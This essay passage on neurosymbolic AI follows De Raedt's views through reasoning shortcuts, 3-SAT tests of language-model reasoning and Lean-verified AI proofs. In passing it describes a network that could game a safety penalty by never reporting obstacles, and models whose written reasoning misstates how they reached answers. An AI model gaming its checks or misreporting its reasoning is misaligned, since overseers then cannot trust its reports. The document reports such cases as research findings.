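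The emergency rule does better than its four solutions might suggest, because the network recognises pedestrians correctly in all four and can only be wrong about the light when a pedestrian is present. But someone has to think of the ambulance before training. Recognising each concept separately is natural when each digit has its own picture, but much harder when one camera image shows the whole street.

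In one experiment, Marconato and colleagues trained networks to add digits. If the training sums are only 0 + 1 = 1 and 0 + 2 = 2, a network can read 0 as 1, 1 as 0 and 2 as 1 and still get both right. Shortcut concepts learned from the digits 0, 1 and 2 failed on sums with other digits. They also failed on multiplying the same digits, as one would expect, since 0 × 2 becomes 1 × 1. Across four data sets, the researchers found shortcuts even when the training data were plentiful and unbiased, and they found no remedy that worked widely. DeepProbLog, which rules out forbidden answers, and semantic loss, which only penalizes them, are both vulnerable, so making a constraint hard does not solve this problem.

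*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. The driving rule has one, since swapping "pedestrian" and "red light" leaves it unchanged. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) still call finding effective remedies that don't require a lot of labelling an open problem in their overview *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, revised in August 2026. They also point out that shortcuts undermine formal verification. A proof that a car always stops when "pedestrian" is true guarantees little if the network does not use that symbol for pedestrians.

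The 2023 shield mostly avoids this danger because Yang and colleagues trained its sensors separately, on 2,000 to 3,000 randomly generated images per game, and then kept them fixed. If they had trained the sensors through the shield, the network could have reduced the safety penalty to zero by never reporting an obstacle. Training the sensors separately requires correct labels, which take almost no effort to get in a simulated game but which people would have to provide for a real street.

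## Testing whether language models reason

De Raedt argues for joining neural networks with logic on the premise that a network does not learn to reason from data alone. When he won the European grant for DeepLog in April 2024, he said in the announcement by KU Leuven (2024) that language models like ChatGPT learn from vast sets of data, "but they have no notion of logic or probability", and are therefore not reliable for all tasks.

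The claim about reliability is much weaker than the claim about logic. People who reason well still make mistakes, so a language model might be able to reason and still be unreliable. De Raedt and three colleagues tested what models can do in a study they released in 2024 and substantially rewrote in 2025, and the two versions reach different conclusions.

### A puzzle with adjustable difficulty

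The researchers adopted Bottou's definition of reasoning and wanted a test that a model could not pass by recalling facts or questions from its training data. They chose 3-SAT, the problem of making each variable true or false so that a list of conditions is met, each of which can be met in three ways. Many problems in planning and logic can be rewritten in this form.

They presented it as a puzzle about ordering food. Jay likes nachos and ratatouille and dislikes pie, so he is happy if the group orders nachos, orders ratatouille, or leaves out pie. The paper's example has five dishes and six people with tastes like these. Ordering ratatouille and leaving out the burger pleases all six. The model has to find a menu that pleases everyone or answer that none exists.

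How hard a random puzzle is depends mostly on the number of people per dish. A random menu disappoints a given person only if all three of that person's wishes go wrong, which happens one time in eight. With ten dishes there are 1,024 possible menus, so with *m* people the expected number of menus that please everyone is

1,024 × (7/8)^*m*.

That is about 71 menus for 20 people, 3 for 43 people and 0.02 for 80 people. With 20 people, a solver (a program that searches for an answer) soon finds one of the many menus that work. With 80, it reaches contradictions quickly, so it can soon stop. With 43, there may be a few working menus or none, and the solver can follow a wrong choice for a long time before reaching a contradiction.

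In large puzzles, the chance that a solution exists drops sharply from almost 1 to almost 0 near 4.267 conditions per variable, or people per dish. Solvers also take longest near this threshold. The formula above would put the drop at about 5.19, where the average number of solutions falls below one. The real threshold is lower because a few puzzles with very many solutions pull up the average.

The puzzles in the study had at most ten dishes, which gives at most 1,024 possible menus. A computer can try them all in an instant, and ordinary solvers handle thousands of variables without error. The study therefore tests whether a language model can search a very small puzzle systematically, without skipping any possibilities.

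### Two versions, two answers

For the first version, *Can Large Language Models Reason?*, Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2024) tested mainly GPT-4 Turbo on about 6,000 puzzles drawn from a pool of 60,000. The model did well on easy puzzles, but its accuracy fell to about 10% when it had to produce a solution in the hard region. They concluded that language models are "incapable of performing true reasoning", and thought larger models were unlikely to do radically better on the hard puzzles.

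They attributed the models' success on easy puzzles to statistical cues. For example, a very long list of conditions usually means that no solution exists, so a model can often answer correctly from the length alone. Such cues help little near the threshold.

The paper points out that ordinary solvers are also fast on easy puzzles because they use rules of thumb that exploit patterns in them, and nobody concludes from this that solvers do not reason. The important difference is that a solver's shortcuts never make it declare a solvable puzzle impossible, whereas a guess based on length can. Poor results near the threshold are good evidence that GPT-4 could not search reliably, but they don't show that it got every easy puzzle right by guessing.

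*Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (Hazra, Venturato and colleagues, 2025), the second version, came out in April 2025 and used about 5,000 puzzles and newer models. The accuracy of GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3 again dropped to about 10% on hard puzzles. DeepSeek R1, which writes out many intermediate steps before it answers, did better on the hard puzzles than the others did on the easy ones. Its accuracy also stayed about the same whether a puzzle had many solutions or few, as a solver's would. On 2-SAT, a simpler version of the problem with two options per condition, R1 was almost perfect, while the other models got worse near that problem's own threshold.

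The comparison with V3 matters most for De Raedt's argument because R1 is V3 with further training and no added logic engine. The researchers suggest that the improvement came from reinforcement learning, the same trial-and-reward training that the driving agents use. V3 had mostly learned to continue text, which may teach a model to imitate the style of an argument more than to reason through one.

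The researchers also read what R1 wrote while working. The model picked a value for one variable, derived what followed, and went back to an earlier choice when it hit a contradiction. It used several tricks from textbook solvers, such as starting with the variables that occur most often. GPT-4o took the conditions one after another and never went back. The researchers wrote that R1 "shows signs of having learned the underlying reasoning" and called this a step change.

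R1 was still neither sound nor complete. A sound method never draws a false conclusion, and a complete one finds a solution whenever one exists. R1 sometimes left part of the search unexplored and declared a solvable puzzle impossible. It also lost track of details, such as checking only 47 of 48 conditions or treating a value as settled after going back and erasing it. Its search was less orderly on the food puzzles than on the same problems written as lists of numbers.

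A person working through 48 conditions by hand would make the same kinds of mistakes, and most of us would call that careless reasoning rather than a lack of reasoning. So within a year, evidence from De Raedt's own group had made the strong claim in his 2024 statement outdated, at least for R1. The evidence still supported the weak claim. Both versions of the study tested models from early 2025 or before, so we can infer little from their percentages about the models people use now.

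### Letting a solver do the search

The first version includes another experiment, which supports De Raedt's argument more directly. Hazra and colleagues asked GPT-4 only to translate each food puzzle into the input format of a solver called MiniSAT, which then did the search. Accuracy rose to nearly 100% at every level of difficulty. Giving GPT-4 the bare formula instead of the food story had made little difference, so the gain must have come from the solver.

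Even though R1 had done much better, the 2025 version still recommends using language models to propose ideas and calling solvers where completeness matters. This advice applies De Raedt's principle that one should not learn what one already knows to a method. Computer scientists have had good search procedures for 3-SAT since the 1960s, so it makes little sense to rely on a network's imperfect version of one.

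The experiment was a favourable case, though, because each person's tastes correspond to exactly one condition, so translating them is almost mechanical. Hazra and colleagues note that, in general, someone or something must first recognise the type of problem, and a suitable solver must exist. They also concede that the 3-SAT problems people meet in practice are often easy.

### A proof that nobody had read

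In his August 2025 conversation with Demers, De Raedt said he would next like to see language models used to build reliable proof systems that do "real logical reasoning with guarantees". He added that this was "not happening yet".

Even then this was a little too pessimistic. In 2024 Google DeepMind had presented AlphaProof, in which a neural network proposes the steps of a mathematical proof and Lean, a program that verifies formally written proofs, checks every step. Still, AlphaProof worked on competition problems, and it was reasonable to doubt that the approach would soon reach research level.

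It did so within about a year. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and had written its results out fully in Lean, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude. It is 17 million lines of Lean, which would take 197 days to read at one line per second without a break.

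A day later the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four checks:

- The statement of the hypothesis is correct. It was already in Mathlib, and experts had vetted it.
- The code compiles. Dozens of people reported that it does, and they obtained the same proof file.
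- The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared them.
- The proof itself is valid. Several checkers accepted it, including some that outsiders had written in other programming languages.

Someone can cheat in Lean by adding an axiom that assumes what they are supposed to prove. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland (2026) found that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. He ran these checks with Claude Code, a programming tool based on Claude. Using Claude carries a limited risk of circularity because the verdicts come from the checking programs, which anyone can run again.

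These results count against De Raedt's view of what neural networks can't do. Claude could not have memorised a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because none existed. Lean can reject a bad step, but it did not write the 17 million lines. If reasoning means combining what one already knows to answer a new question, Claude did a great deal of it, and the best language models can no longer be described as having "no notion of logic".

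The same results support his view of where trust comes from. People trusted the proof because a symbolic program had checked all of it. They didn't have to believe that Claude reasons reliably, and no group of people could have checked 17 million lines by hand in a day. The proof also builds on Mathlib, a large body of mathematics that people had already written in a form Lean can check, so the background knowledge was symbolic too.

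They fit less well with De Raedt's idea that a proof is, in a sense, the explanation. KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026), a German news report, pointed out on 22 November that nobody had yet understood the proof when the community certified it. Anyone could be sure that the hypothesis is true without being able to say why. In DeepProbLog a proof is one line of addition, and it explains the answer well. A proof guarantees its result even when nobody can follow it, but evidently explains the result only when it is short enough, or well enough organised, for a person to follow.

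De Raedt also told Demers that he does not believe artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities, will be solved in the next few years. Some of his students disagree. AI's success with mathematical proofs does not refute his forecast, since a system can excel at proofs and do poorly at much else, and the few years have not yet passed. But De Raedt had never expected to see computers write programs well in his lifetime, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on his sense of how fast AI will progress.

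### Is a language model with a proof checker neurosymbolic?

Whether the Riemann proof is a success for neurosymbolic AI depends on how one defines the term. De Raedt told Demers that he usually prefers the narrow meaning, which he finds more challenging. De Smet and De Raedt (2025) turn it into a formula in *Defining Neurosymbolic AI*. For every possible state of affairs, the formula multiplies a number for how well that state satisfies the logic by a number for how much weight the network gives it, then adds up the results.

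De Smet and De Raedt use the example rule that a mathematician is happy only with a coffee or a publication. Suppose a network processes a camera image and assigns "happy" a probability of 0.8, "coffee" 0.5 and "publication" 0.2. Of the eight possible combinations, only being happy with no coffee and no publication breaks the rule, and its probability is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.32. The logic assigns that combination a 0 and the other seven a 1, so the rule holds with probability 0.68. They show how 26 existing systems, including DeepProbLog and semantic loss, fit this scheme.

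The formula can be made to fit Claude and Lean as well. Each text that Claude might write is treated as a state of affairs, and Lean assigns 1 to valid proofs and 0 to everything else. The sum is then the probability that Claude writes a valid proof. But nobody needs to calculate that probability, because a single valid proof is enough. The formula describes systems that weigh many possibilities against each other, which is not how Lean certified the Riemann hypothesis.

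Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues (2026) use the term "neurosymbolic" more broadly in *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI*. They judge a system by how explicitly it reasons, what assurances it gives, how well people can exchange knowledge with it, and how it learns. They count AlphaProof and language models that call tools as neurosymbolic. De Raedt is not among the paper's 17 authors, but they include Artur d'Avila Garcez and Luis Lamb, whose strict description of the field De Smet and De Raedt adopted a year earlier.

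In the broad sense of the term, neurosymbolic AI clearly includes Claude with Lean, and it had a very successful autumn. But that success then came from the kind of ad hoc tool use that De Raedt had criticised in April 2026. Lean's guarantee applies to the finished proof however the model arrived at it, so the connection between the two can be as ad hoc as one likes. Henry Kautz, who had defended such loose combinations, can cite the Riemann proof as evidence for his side.

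Probability, the third part of De Raedt's slogan, also plays a smaller role here than he would expect. Chiatti and colleagues note that in systems like AlphaProof, the network can learn from the outcome of the formal reasoning. The network's choices are still probabilistic, but Lean returns only a yes or no, which is enough for reinforcement learning. De Raedt's argument that learning from logic requires graded values still holds for systems that learn by calculating through the rules, as DeepProbLog does.

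### Where no checker exists

Lean could guarantee the Riemann proof because mathematicians had already stated precisely what had to be proved. Few tasks outside mathematics come with such a statement. The rules for a tax return are mostly written down, but when a doctor asks a language model what is wrong with a patient, there is no formal definition of a correct diagnosis that a program could use to check the answer.

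In such cases people have to rely on the model itself, and in August 2026 Chiatti and colleagues described invented facts as a persistent problem of language models. Tools help, since whether a program runs gives at least some evidence. But the model may also choose the wrong tool or misread its result, and in a long task an early mistake like this can spoil all the later steps. Checking each step separately does not prevent that unless someone has also specified what the whole task should achieve.

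At the forum that De Raedt co-organised in April 2026, Leslie Valiant, a Turing Award winner at Harvard, told WASP that he expects AI to spread fastest where mistakes are tolerable, as in customer service. He said health care will require far more caution. He also said that many systems only appear to reason, while reproducing patterns from their training data or calling other software. His claim about reasoning has held up less well than his forecast, at least for mathematics.

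Hazra and colleagues read the steps R1 wrote down and found the conditions it had overlooked. They included R1 partly because its developers let outsiders see those steps, while the makers of other leading reasoning models hid them or showed them only on a website. However, earlier research cited in the 2024 version found that models can give biased accounts of their reasoning that do not match how they reached the answer. A reader can therefore check whether a language model's written argument is valid but, unlike with ProbLog, cannot be sure that this argument produced the answer.
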